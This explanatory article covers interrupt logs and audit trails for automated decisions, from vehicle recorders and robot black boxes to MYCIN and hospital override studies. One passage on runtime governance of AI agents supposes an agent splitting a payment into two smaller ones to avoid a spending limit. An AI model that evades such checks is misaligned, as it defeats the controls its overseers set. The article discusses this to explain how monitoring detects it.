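# Interrupt logs and audit trails as a way to inspect automated decisions

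## What an interrupt log is

An interrupt log is the part of a software system's audit trail that records conflicts, such as when a rule stops an action the software proposed or a person overrides the software. Each entry gives the type of event, a reason and a time. Auditors, engineers and accident investigators read these entries to find out what an automated system did. Often they also want to know why, which is harder to learn from a log.

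In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out through other programs. The company lets the agent pay up to 10,000 euros without approval. When the agent proposes a payment of 12,400 euros, the system holds it at 14:03:07 UTC and asks an employee, who approves it at 14:03:11. This adds two entries to the log.

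| Time (UTC) | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:07 | Rule held a proposed payment | 12,400 EUR is over the limit of 10,000 EUR |
| 14:03:11 | Person overrode the hold | "Known supplier", picked from a list |

If the entries are accurate, they show that the limit was in force, that it stopped the payment, and that an employee lifted the hold four seconds later, which is little time to read an invoice. They don't show how the agent arrived at 12,400 euros. The invoice may have listed that amount, or it may have listed 1,240 and the agent misread it. The entries also don't show whether the employee opened the invoice before picking "Known supplier". A payment of 9,900 euros to a fraudster would have left no entry here, because no rule or person would have stopped it.

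### The terms

An automated decision system is software that makes or proposes decisions with little or no human judgement in each case, ranging from fixed rules to AI agents. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* draws a slightly different boundary, covering any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, this includes a program that only gives a score or summary to an officer who then decides, but not one that applies a plain legal criterion such as a minimum age of 18. Excluding such criteria from logging would be a mistake, because a plain criterion is the kind of rule that blocks an action and produces a log entry.

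An audit trail is a chronological record of a system's activity, kept so that someone else can check it later. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines the term in its glossary entry *audit trail*. The record must be "sufficient to enable the reconstruction and examination of the sequence of events" around a security-relevant transaction, so a file of timestamps may not qualify.

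A conflict event occurs when two things that bear on a decision disagree. They may be a rule and an action, as with the limit and the payment, or a person and the system, as when the employee lifts the hold. Two components can also disagree, as when the program that reads invoices extracts one bank account number and the supplier database holds another. Two rules can disagree too, as when one requires payment within 30 days and another freezes payments to any supplier in a dispute. The software writes a log entry only when the disagreement meets a condition called the trigger.

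"Interrupt log" is a descriptive label for the entries that record such events, not a standard term. The phrase already has another meaning in embedded computing, where an interrupt is a signal that makes a processor break off its current work and run a short routine. IAR's *Interrupt Log window*, part of a debugger for embedded processors, lists when the processor enters and leaves each such routine, along with the source of the signal and its status. A search for "interrupt log" will mostly return results about this other meaning.

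No rival term has become standard either. In *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, Solozobov (2026) surveyed more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that covered all four of the things he was looking for: the machine-learning model, the rules, the links between systems, and the information that overseers need. He was arguing for his own schema, which he judged to be the only one that covers all four, so his scoring deserves some caution, but the gaps he lists are concrete. The nearest existing format comes from Open Policy Agent, a widely used program for checking actions against rules. It records the input to a rule, the result and the rule's version, but not human overrides. A company that relied on it alone would have the entry for 14:03:07 but not the human override at 14:03:11.

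### Log, trace and explanation

A log lists the events that somebody chose to record. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) describes the most basic kind, which records only that an action occurred, when it occurred, and whether it was permitted. An execution trace records every step the software took. An explanation gives the reason the system produced this output rather than another.

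In the purchasing example, the log is two lines long. A full trace would include the invoice text as the agent received it, each query to the supplier database, every arithmetic operation inside the language model, and the comparison of 12,400 with 10,000. An explanation, which a reader would still have to work out from the full trace, might fit in a sentence: the agent proposed 12,400 euros because the invoice total was 12,400, and it would have proposed 9,000 if the total had been 9,000.

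The gap between log and trace is an old one in computer security. NIST's *An Introduction to Computer Security*, a handbook for US agencies, separates event logs from the recording of every keystroke, which it treats as a special case. The gap between trace and explanation needs more care, because a trace looks as if it ought to explain. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, argued that it need not, and that an explanation needs no trace. Courts don't ask for the signals in a witness's neurons, and by the same token nobody needs "the flow of bits" through an AI system. On their account an explanation should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the output. It does so if it answers at least one of three questions:

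- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar-looking cases come out differently, or two different ones alike?

An investigator can pursue all of these from outside the system by changing its inputs and observing the outputs. For example, an investigator can test whether race affected a loan decision by submitting the same application with only the race changed. This works even when the model is a trade secret, because the lender doesn't have to disclose it. But the test requires the original inputs, and Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that AI systems don't store these automatically, so someone has to decide in advance to keep them. The two entries in the purchasing log would not be enough, because they don't include the invoice.

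Some designers deliberately leave explanations out of the log. Faramesh, a control layer that checks an AI agent's actions before they run, records whether it permitted, deferred or denied each action, along with the time and the policy version. According to Solozobov, it omits the agent's reasoning to keep the record deterministic. As a result, the record can't establish whether the agent meant to do the right thing.

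### What counts as a cause

The second question on that list supplies a working definition of the cause of a decision: a factor was a cause if changing it would have changed the output. In symbols, let the system be a function *f* that turns inputs *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ into an output *y*. Input *x*ᵢ was a cause of *y* if replacing it with some other plausible value, and leaving the rest alone, makes *f* return something other than *y*. (A language model may return different outputs for identical inputs. There one has to compare how often each output appears.)

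The amount was a cause of the hold at 14:03:07, because a payment of 9,000 euros would not have triggered it. Changing only the supplier's name would not have removed the hold, so the name was not a cause. The employee's approval was one cause of the payment, which would not have gone through without it.

A stated reason is faithful if it names what actually influenced the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues treat an explanation as a small rule that predicts the system's output, and they test it by changing the inputs slightly and checking whether the rule and the system still agree. They expect agreement only in related cases, since the explanation for a frail, elderly patient's treatment may not apply to a young cancer patient. "Over the limit" passes this test easily. "Known supplier" is harder to check, because nobody can rerun the employee's decision at 14:03:07 with an unknown supplier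 on the screen. A language model's written account of its own decision can be tested, and some of these accounts have failed in experiments.

Kacianka, Kelbert and Pretschner (2016), in *Towards a Unified Model of Accountability Infrastructures*, adopt the same definition from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, and acknowledge many examples where the simple version fails. In one of Pearl's examples, two riflemen in a firing squad shoot a prisoner on a captain's order. If either one had held his fire, the prisoner would still be dead, so on the simple test neither shot was a cause. Rules can overlap in the same way. Suppose the 12,400-euro payment had also gone to a supplier on a frozen list. Removing only the limit, or only taking the supplier off the list, would then have changed nothing, yet a log entry naming either one would be reasonable. An investigator has to change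 both together to see their effect.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that an AI system can reconstruct a person's age or sex from shopping data. Changing only the field marked "sex" may therefore leave the output the same, even though information about the person's sex still affects it through other fields.

A log entry can be accurate and include a time and a reason, yet still not show what caused an event. Kacianka and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot alone in a room with a vase, which the owner later finds in pieces. The robot's log records a collision at a certain time because a bumper was pressed in, but such robots bump into walls all day. An expert might notice that wall collisions come about 30 seconds apart when the robot crosses the room and 5 seconds apart when it turns a corner, so a collision after 15 seconds suggests an unexpected object, likely the vase. The robot could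 also have hit a cat, which then jumped into the vase. Logging the robot's position every five seconds might have shown which happened, but someone would have had to anticipate that position would matter. Kacianka and colleagues accept that "We do not know" will sometimes be the best answer available.

### Where the idea comes from

Before computers, accountants kept audit trails, which were documents that let an auditor trace a ledger total back to individual transactions. Computer security later adopted the term. According to NIST's handbook, an event record should generally specify when the event occurred, which user it belongs to, which program or command started it, and the result, but the list does not include a reason. The handbook describes an early version of the conflict event, the failed log-on, and criticizes some systems because they could record only successful ones. Its argument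 for keeping conflicts separate from other events is that a guard who gets a message every time somebody opens a door stops paying attention, so only exceptions should stand out.

The other precursor is the flight recorder. Larger aircraft began carrying flight recorders in 1958. At first these recorded little more than navigation data, control surface positions and the pilots' control inputs. Modern ones record more than 1,000 parameters, including autopilot settings. Road vehicles later got event data recorders, and UN Regulation 157 now requires cars with automated lane keeping to record events such as the driver taking over.

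Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed the same for robots and autonomous systems, with a device that continuously records sensor data and relevant internal states. They considered it critical to discovering why and how a robot had caused an accident. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claimed further that such a box would let an investigator discover "exactly why" a robot decided wrongly. That is plausible for the kind of robot the paper discusses, which has a separate module that reasons about ethics in explicit steps, so the recorded states are themselves the reasoning. The claim doesn't carry over to a neural network, whose recorded internal states are long lists of numbers. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, a paper on a draft transparency standard, wrote more cautiously that accident investigators need the events leading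 up to the accident and, "ideally", details of the internal decision process.

By then Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, was writing the code. In Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021) he gave an example of a decision entry for a small wheeled robot: the number 2 for "turn left", 40 for the degrees, and the text "avoid obstacle right" as the reason. A draft open standard for social robots, meaning robots designed to interact with people, came from Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. The recorder keeps one record about the robot (its name, its maker and a person responsible for it), one about the state of the recorder, and a long series of records of operation, in which the newest overwrites the oldest once storage is full. Those operating records have these main fields:

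| Field | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ebbD, ebbT | Date and time on the recorder's clock | Required |
| botT | Time on the robot's own clock, which may differ | Required |
| actD, actV | Position demanded of a motor, and the actual position | Optional |
| irSe, tchS, micI, camF | Infrared, touch, sound and camera data | Optional |
| txtC, txtR | A user's command, and the robot's reply | Optional |
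| decC | Four-digit code for the robot's decision, with a reason if there is one | Optional |
| chkS | Checksum over the record | Required |

The draft standard requires the two clocks but makes the reason for a decision optional. A manufacturer may leave out the decision field, or fill in the code and leave the reason blank. The manufacturer or operator also decides what each code means. In *A draft open standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Robohub, 2022), Winfield called the draft incomplete and asked for comments.

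Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder can't disturb the robot. Winfield and colleagues noticed that this conflicts with one of their own hopes for the recorder, which is that a robot could use it to answer the question "Why did you just do that?" To answer, the robot has to read the recorder, so data no longer flow only one way.

Most of what the recorder stores is routine. By default it samples motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and might save a camera image every ten. Conflict events appear among these records at irregular times. In the draft's sample log, a user overrides the robot with the command "Halt" and later releases it with "Run". (The sample stamps both commands 08:40:27.100, apparently by mistake, since "Run" appears between records from 08:40:38 and 08:40:40.) The recorder stores each command's type and time, but the command field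 has no place for the user's reason. The recorder also makes no separate entry when a motor fails to reach the position demanded of it, so an investigator has to find the failure by comparing the demanded and actual positions in the routine data.

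## What makes the system write an entry, and how events are typed

A conflict leaves an entry only if the software checks for it. In the purchasing example, the path from conflict to entry had five steps:

1. The payment program ran a check, comparing 12,400 euros with the limit of 10,000.
2. The amount was over the limit, which met the trigger condition.
3. The program held the payment.
4. It assigned the event a type, "Rule held a proposed payment".
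5. It stored the type, the reason and the time.

Any of these steps can go wrong. If the agent pays through a second program that has no limit, no check runs. If somebody has typed the limit as 100,000, the check runs and finds nothing. Engineers sometimes test a new rule by letting it write entries without stopping anything, so an entry alone doesn't prove that the payment was stopped. If the program assigns the wrong type, an auditor who filters the log by type will miss the entry. The software can also lose an entry after the trigger has fired, as a later section explains.

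### The list in UN Regulation 157

The clearest legal model of such a log is paragraph 8 of *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), on automated lane keeping. A car with this system steers, accelerates and brakes by itself at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The driver can override it at any time. The regulation lists 16 occurrences that the car's recorder must store. It defines an occurrence circularly, as an event that requires storage, so in practice the list determines what goes into the log.

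Only two of the 16 come with a set of permitted reasons:

| Occurrence | Permitted reasons |
|---|---|
| Deactivation of the system | Driver switches it off; driver overrides it by steering; driver overrides it with the accelerator while holding the wheel; driver overrides it with the brake while holding the wheel |
| Transition demand (the car signals the driver to take over) | Planned event; unplanned event; driver unavailable; driver absent or unbuckled; system failure; driver brakes; driver accelerates; driver switches on the indicator |

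The other 14 include activation, a detected collision, a severe failure, the start and end of an emergency manoeuvre, and the car's suppression of the driver's input. The regulation allows this suppression when the system detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision. None of the 14 has a list of reasons. For an emergency manoeuvre, for example, the recorder must store the start and end times but need not record what the car was avoiding.

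Each entry must also give the date and the time to the second, accurate to within one second. An investigator must be able to identify the software version installed on the car at that moment. An update can change what triggers an entry, so two cars of the same model may produce different logs on the same stretch of road.

An event's type can depend on details a driver would hardly notice. If the driver brakes with a hand on the wheel, the system switches off and the recorder stores a deactivation, but braking with no hand on the wheel produces a transition demand.

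An ordinary handover fits the list badly. Under an earlier version, *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) in the Official Journal of the European Union, the system also switches off when an attentive driver takes hold of the wheel in response to a transition demand. The driver hasn't used the off switch and may not have steered, so none of the four reasons describes what happened. The list is only a minimum, and a manufacturer may add a reason of its own. An investigator who compares two makes of car may then find the same event under different reasons. (California has its own categories for handovers in self-driving tests, which a later section covers.)

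### A reason that names no cause

Suppose a car's recorder holds these entries:

| Time (UTC) | Occurrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 08:15:02 | Activation | |
| 08:41:37 | Transition demand | Unplanned event |
| 08:41:44 | Deactivation | Override by steering |

If the log entries are accurate, the system was active for about 27 minutes and the driver took control seven seconds after the car's signal, but the entries don't show why the car gave the signal. The United Nations text defines an unplanned event as a situation that is unknown in advance but very likely to happen, and that requires a transition demand. Its examples are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. All five would produce the same entry, as would a shadow that the camera mistook for a gap in the markings.

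"Unplanned event" therefore only rules out a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the car's route, and doesn't identify a cause in the sense defined earlier. An investigator can narrow the possibilities a little, because the 2021 text requires the manufacturer to declare the types of situations in which the car will issue a transition demand. To narrow them further, the investigator needs other evidence, such as weather reports or another driver's dashcam footage.

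Such coarse reasons suit the recorder's main purposes, which are to monitor safety performance and to identify when the automated system was in control. A UN working party agreed on these purposes, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. The data could also help settle liability, but that was not the primary goal. The three entries establish that the system was still active at 08:41:40, whatever was on the road. Some details of the 2023 text may have changed since, because GlobalAutoRegs (2025) lists an amendment that the UN's vehicle forum adopted in June 2025.

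### Thresholds

Many of the listed events depend on a threshold that the entry doesn't record. The version in the Official Journal of the European Union gives several of these thresholds. For example, the car must issue a transition demand once the driver has been out of the seat for more than one second, so a driver who leaves the seat for 0.8 seconds need not trigger an entry.

The car takes longer to issue a transition demand when the driver stays seated but stops paying attention. It monitors signs such as blinking, head movement and use of the controls, and must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two of these have confirmed that the driver is available in the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must issue a transition demand.

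If a driver falls asleep at 08:00:00, the transition demand may come as late as 08:00:45, and the log records that later time. At 60 km/h, the car has travelled 750 metres by then. A driver who wakes up after 12 seconds of warning may leave no trace, because the warning isn't among the 16 occurrences that trigger an entry. Counting "driver unavailable" entries will therefore probably underestimate how often drivers doze off.

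The 2023 text also sets a threshold for emergency manoeuvres, and applies the term only where braking at less than 5 m/s² could not avoid the collision. If a van cuts in and the car avoids it by braking at 4.5 m/s², hard enough to stop from 60 km/h in under four seconds, the regulation does not require an entry.

The recorder must keep the start and end of a lane change only if they are followed within 30 seconds by an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision, an aborted lane change, or a trigger from the car's event data recorder. It must also keep the start if the driver overrides the system within five seconds. Because these events happen later, the software has to hold the entry provisionally and then keep or drop it.

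This saves space, which matters because new entries overwrite the oldest ones once the storage is full. It also makes the log useless for some statistics. A recorder that keeps only the required entries might hold 20 lane changes, all followed by trouble, and none of the thousands that went smoothly, so nobody could use it to work out how risky a lane change is.

### The wider regulation of 2026

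In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general. UN News expected them to enter into force about a month later (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the new regulation is number 185 and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. These vehicles must also carry a recorder.

The new recorder stores more than flags. According to the *DSSAD guidance document* on GlobalAutoRegs, it should log time-stamped events such as activation, deactivation, fallback responses, and leaving the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for. Around a trigger such as a collision, it should also store a series of measurements, including the vehicle's motion and sensor data. This guidance is now in an annex of the regulation, according to the expert group's status report on GlobalAutoRegs.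 An April 2026 proposal, *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, would require images from seven seconds before a trigger until seven seconds after it. The recording rules changed again before the June vote, so the adopted wording may differ.

Images could show an investigator what led to an "unplanned event" entry, for example roadworks. But an orderly handover at roadworks involves no collision, so the recorder would store a flag and no images unless the rules count such a handover as a trigger.

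The choice of trigger therefore matters more under the new rules, and negotiators disagreed about it. A collision is an obvious trigger, but it leaves out near misses. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, lists near misses among the events that the data should help people understand. GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project* lists a European Commission proposal of November 2025 for a trigger based on time to collision. In its simplest form, time to collision is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A gap of 20 metres closing at 10 metres per second gives two seconds, so a threshold of three seconds would capture the event but one of 1.5 seconds would not.

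A trigger can also fire too often. In *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, the carmakers' association OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA argued that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash in heavy vehicles and too sensitive a trigger for storing measurements over several months. Their members would have to pay for the storage, so they have a reason to prefer fewer recordings, but the problem seems real. A lorry driver who brakes hard for a red light would set off the recorder, and enough such recordings could overwrite the one an investigator needs.

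### Two designs for AI systems

A driver pressing the brake is easy to detect, but a conflict inside an AI system may involve quantities that software can only estimate. In *The Hard Part Is ∆*, Hughes and Nguyen (2026) propose a log for conflicts between values, such as truth and "grace" (their word for considerate delivery) when a medical chatbot gives a prognosis. They define a conflict as a case where improving one value by at least a set amount means giving up at least a set amount of the other. The system samples several possible answers and estimates how well each serves each value, with a range of uncertainty. It logs a conflict only if the gain and the loss both exceed their thresholds at a set level of confidence.

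Here is an example with invented scores between 0 and 1 and a threshold of 0.05 for both values:

| Answer | Truth | Grace |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| Gentle | 0.65 to 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.88 |

Switching from the gentle answer to the blunt one gains at least 0.10 in truth (0.85 − 0.75) and loses at least 0.14 in grace (0.72 − 0.58). Both exceed their 0.05 thresholds, so the system logs a conflict and the size of each excess. If the ranges for grace were 0.30 to 0.70 and 0.60 to 1.00, they would overlap, and the system couldn't confidently infer a loss. It would then abstain from classifying the conflict, handle the request with its most cautious procedure, and log the abstention with its confidence and the reason. It also abstains if tests show that its confidence estimates are unreliable. Without the abstention entry, a reader couldn't tell whether the system had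 found no conflict or had been unable to decide.

The thresholds become stricter as the stakes rise, so the same two answers may produce an entry in a cancer consultation but none in a casual chat. This makes counts from different settings hard to compare.

Hughes and Nguyen type their conflicts by where the disagreement comes from:

- conceptual: a term is ambiguous
- proxy: the score measures something other than the value itself
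- contextual: the stakes have changed
- epistemic: the facts are uncertain
- normative: two values really do pull apart

The system separates proxy conflicts from normative ones by rerunning the case with better evidence and narrower ranges, and by testing whether the score still tracks the value. If the conflict disappears, engineers should fix the measurement. If it persists, the system needs a policy on which value to favour. When the result is unclear, the system treats the conflict as normative and logs the uncertainty, so a count of "normative" entries will include some doubtful cases. The paper doesn't give threshold values or measure how many conflicts the detector would miss.

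Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, types events by what the software does about them. Existing programs that check actions against rules return only "allow" or "deny", which Tallam considers too little for AI agents. The architecture has six types of interruption instead. For the purchasing agent they might look like this:

| Interruption | Invented example |
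|---|---|
| Pause | The software halts the agent partway through a batch of payments |
| Escalate | It sends the 12,400-euro payment to an employee |
| Narrow | It removes the agent's permission to add new suppliers |
| Modify | It moves a payment from today to the due date |
| Defer | It holds a payment until the goods arrive |
| Rollback | It reverses a payment already made |

An auditor learns more from these types than from "deny", but they describe the response and not the conflict. The software may have escalated a payment because it was over the limit or because the bank account number looked wrong. To count how often the limit stopped a payment, an auditor also needs the reason.

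Tallam's design can also detect conflicts that build up over several actions. Suppose the agent splits the 12,400 euros into two payments of 6,200. Each is under the limit, so a program that checks each payment separately will allow both and write no entry. To detect the conflict, the program has to keep track of earlier payments and add them up. In Tallam's example, an agent reads confidential material and later in the same session tries to send something outside the company, which would be fine if it hadn't read the material. Tallam tested the core of the rule-checking software, which took a few microseconds per decision, but not yet the full system on a live agent benchmark.

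### Missed conflicts and false alarms

Software rarely errs when it compares two amounts, but a detector that has to estimate or judge will miss some real conflicts and raise some false alarms. For example, suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of which involve a real conflict. Its detector catches 80% of those conflicts and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other 950 decisions.

| | Entry | No entry | Total |
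|---|---|---|---|
| Real conflict | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No conflict | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The log has 59 entries, of which 40 (68%) are genuine. An auditor who reviews all 59 can find the 19 false alarms but not the 10 missed conflicts, because those left no entries.

Anyone who knows the detector's error rates can at least estimate the number of real conflicts. Let *N* be the number of decisions, *c* the number of real conflicts, *s* the share of conflicts the detector catches, and *f* its false-alarm rate. The expected number of entries is *E* = *s* × *c* + *f* × (*N* − *c*), which rearranges to *c* = (*E* − *f* × *N*) / (*s* − *f*). Here, *c* = (59 − 20) / (0.80 − 0.02) = 50.

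The rates have to come from outside the log. An auditor could manually check a random sample of the 941 decisions without an entry. A sample of 100 would contain about one missed conflict on average, and the chance of finding none is about one in three. With a sample of 300, that chance falls to about 2%.

A stricter detector can make the log look better while missing more conflicts. If it catches 60% of real conflicts and raises false alarms on 0.5% of the rest, the log shrinks to about 35 entries, 86% of them genuine, but the missed conflicts double to 20. A company that judged its detector by the share of genuine entries would choose the stricter one.

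The share also depends on how common conflicts are. If only 5 of the 1,000 decisions involved a real conflict, the original detector would produce about 24 entries, 4 of them genuine. An employee reviewing them would find that five out of six were false alarms and might stop looking carefully, like the guard in NIST's handbook who gets a message every time somebody opens a door.

Random sampling gives a fair estimate of how many conflicts were missed, but they may cluster in ways a small sample doesn't reveal. For example, the program that reads invoices may drop the last digit whenever a certain supplier's logo overlaps the amount. A 12,400-euro invoice then becomes 1,240, the agent and the limit check both use the wrong number, and every large invoice from that supplier passes without an entry.

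### When there is no entry

In the first version of the example, 5% of all decisions involve a conflict, compared with 1.1% of decisions without an entry (10 out of 941). So the lack of an entry is evidence that there was no conflict, provided the check ran. A purchasing log with nothing between 14:00 and 15:00 would look the same whether no payment exceeded the limit, somebody had switched off the check, or the agent had paid through another program.

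Designers can make a missing record less ambiguous. Tallam's architecture writes a record for every decision, including the ones it allows, so a payment with no record suggests that the payment bypassed the check or that the record was lost. The rules for automated lane keeping, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, let the driver activate the system only if the recorder is working, and they require a transition demand if the recorder stops.

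The log of the drive above has no entry between the activation at 08:15:02 and the transition demand at 08:41:37. An investigator can be fairly confident that the recorder was working during those 26 minutes, and that the car detected no collision and started no emergency manoeuvre. But the driver could have slept through 12 seconds of warning, and the car could have braked at 4.5 m/s² to avoid a van, without either event producing an entry.

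## Reasons supplied by rules and by people

When a fixed rule stops an action, the software can copy the rule's identifier into the reason field, for example "DOSE-07" for a hospital's limit on the dose of an antibiotic. If no other rule applied, the identifier gives the true reason, because that rule's result caused the stop. An investigator can check this by running the stored rule on the stored order to see whether it still returns "deny".

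This holds only for the identifier. Many logs also include a message for people to read, which somebody wrote separately from the rule. Suppose the hospital lowers the limit from 600 mg to 400 mg and forgets to update the message. The software will then stop an order for 500 mg and show the doctor a message that the order exceeds 600 mg. The identifier also needs a version number, because "DOSE-07" referred to a 600 mg limit before the change and a 400 mg limit after it.

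### When several rules apply

Software that checks many rules needs a policy for combining their results. XACML is a standard language for writing rules about who may do what. The International Telecommunication Union's edition, *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) 3.1* (2024), lists twelve policies for combining results, four of them legacy versions. Under "deny overrides", a single "deny" outweighs any number of "permits", and "permit overrides" does the reverse. Under "first applicable", the software takes the result of the first rule in the list that applies.

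Suppose a doctor orders 600 mg of an antibiotic for a patient whose record lists an allergy to it. Three rules apply:

| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WARD-01 | The doctor works on the patient's ward | Permit |
| DOSE-07 | The dose is over 400 mg | Deny |
| ALLERGY-02 | The record lists an allergy to the drug | Deny |

If the software stops checking once the decision is settled, and logs the rule that settled it, the entry depends on the policy and sometimes on the order of checking:

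| Combining policy | Decision | Rule in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Deny overrides, dose checked before allergy | Deny | DOSE-07 |
| Deny overrides, allergy checked before dose | Deny | ALLERGY-02 |
| Permit overrides | Permit | WARD-01 |
| First applicable, in the order listed above | Permit | WARD-01 |

Under "deny overrides", the order in which the rules are checked doesn't affect the decision, but it determines which reason is recorded. A doctor who sees "DOSE-07" and lowers the dose to 300 mg will then be blocked by the allergy rule. As with the two riflemen, neither rule passes the simple test for a cause. The last two rows are worse for an auditor, because the doctor's order goes through and the log doesn't show that two rules opposed it.

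Overlaps also distort counts. Suppose the software stops 100 orders, of which 30 break only the dose rule, 50 break only the allergy rule and 20 break both. If it checks the dose first, the log will show 50 stops under each rule. If it checks the allergy first, the log will show 30 under the dose rule and 70 under the allergy rule. A manager who reads the first log might expect that removing the dose rule would release 50 orders, but it would release only 30.

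The remedy is to check every rule even after the decision is settled, and to log all the rules that matched along with the policy used to combine them. This takes a little more computing time.

### MYCIN and the reasons behind rules

A rule's identifier shows which rule stopped the action, but not why anyone wrote the rule. Researchers argued about this gap in the 1970s and 1980s while building expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds of if-then rules. MYCIN, an expert system from Stanford University, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It asked a doctor questions, and the doctor could type WHY instead of answering.

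*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces one such consultation. One of MYCIN's questions is whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN displays Rule 343, which uses the answer to work out whether the patient is immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up Rule 395, which uses that result to work out whether the patient has received steroids. A third brings up Rule 543, which treats steroids in a patient with bacterial meningitis as evidence for *E. coli* and two other bacteria. After the consultation, the doctor can also ask how MYCIN concluded that the patient had not received steroids, and it cites Rule 395 and the question that led to that conclusion.

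MYCIN could display its rules, which few logs today can do. But Clancey wanted to use the rules to teach medical students, and found that students could learn surprisingly little from them. For example, one rule forbids prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN had no record of the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. A doctor who knows this can also tell when to break the rule, such as when the infection might kill the child and blackened teeth are the lesser harm.

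The conditions and scores in a rule can also mislead an auditor. MYCIN's rule linking alcoholism to certain kinds of meningitis applies only to patients over 17. The age limit reflects an assumption that children aren't alcoholics and saves the program from asking whether a child is one, but it looks like a medical claim about adults. Rule 543 gives *E. coli* a score of 0.4, which an auditor could mistake for a probability. Clancey explained that such scores generally mix how likely a cause is with how important it is to consider it when choosing treatment.

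Swartout generalized the argument in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*. Explanation systems of the time translated a program's code, or a trace of its execution, into English. These translations could adequately describe what the program did, but they couldn't show why those actions were reasonable. Programmers need that knowledge to write the program, and the finished code runs without it, so logging at run time can't recover it.

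One difficulty with this argument is that the experts may not have the justification either. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reciting steps they normally went through. Justifications also have no natural end. Explaining blackened teeth, for example, leads to the chemistry of bone and then to chemical bonding. Clancey's answer was to stop at something the reader already understands, such as the fact that black teeth are undesirable.

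Clancey described a program that restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in an infection. Its explanation for the alcoholism rule was that alcoholics can inhale secretions that carry bacteria from the throat to the lungs, and that their defences are weak. A larger project, NEOMYCIN, reorganized the rules to separate general strategy, such as considering common causes before unusual ones, from the medical facts. This took many hours with the original rule writers, who had to help work out what their own rules were for.

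Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, instead had one program write another. The first program refined medical facts and general principles step by step into a working adviser and recorded the steps, so the justification for the code existed before the code did. The work grew out of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that adjusted doses of a heart drug.

Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) no longer thought that an explanation of this kind proved a rule correct. He saw it as a rationale that helped later readers interpret why somebody had written the rule, and improve it. Such a rationale is still worth having in an interrupt log, and it takes little effort to provide if whoever sets the DOSE-07 limit writes a few lines at the time and the log entry links to them.

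### Why the action was stopped, and why it was proposed

MYCIN produced its recommendations by applying rules, so a trace of those rules showed how it had reached them. In many current systems, one component proposes an action and another uses a rule to check it. That rule usually receives the proposed action without any information about how it was produced.

"DOSE-07" therefore explains why the software stopped the order for 600 mg, but not why the doctor ordered that dose. The doctor may have meant 60 and typed an extra zero, or may have been following a protocol for severe infections that allows the higher dose. The log entry would be the same either way. The rule worked correctly if the doctor made a typing error, but somebody should change it if the doctor was following the protocol.

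A reason for an override explains yet another decision, the person's choice to let the action through. In hospitals, the doctor who overrides an alert often wrote the order, so a reason such as "Per protocol" may explain the order too. An employee who approves an AI agent's payment has no inside knowledge of the agent's decision. Hospital alerts are therefore a favourable case for reasons supplied by people, and researchers have most often compared recorded reasons with what happened in that setting.

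### Reasons picked from a list

Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, studied warnings about drug interactions in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Between 2009 and 2011 the software issued 24,849 warnings, and doctors and other prescribers overrode about 60% of them. To override one, they had to pick a reason from a list of five. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and compared these 496 overrides with the patients' records.

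They judged 338 of the overrides (68%) clinically appropriate, mostly on the basis of how dangerous the two drugs are together. They then checked whether the records bore out the reasons:

| Reason picked | Overrides checked | Borne out by the record |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (81%) |

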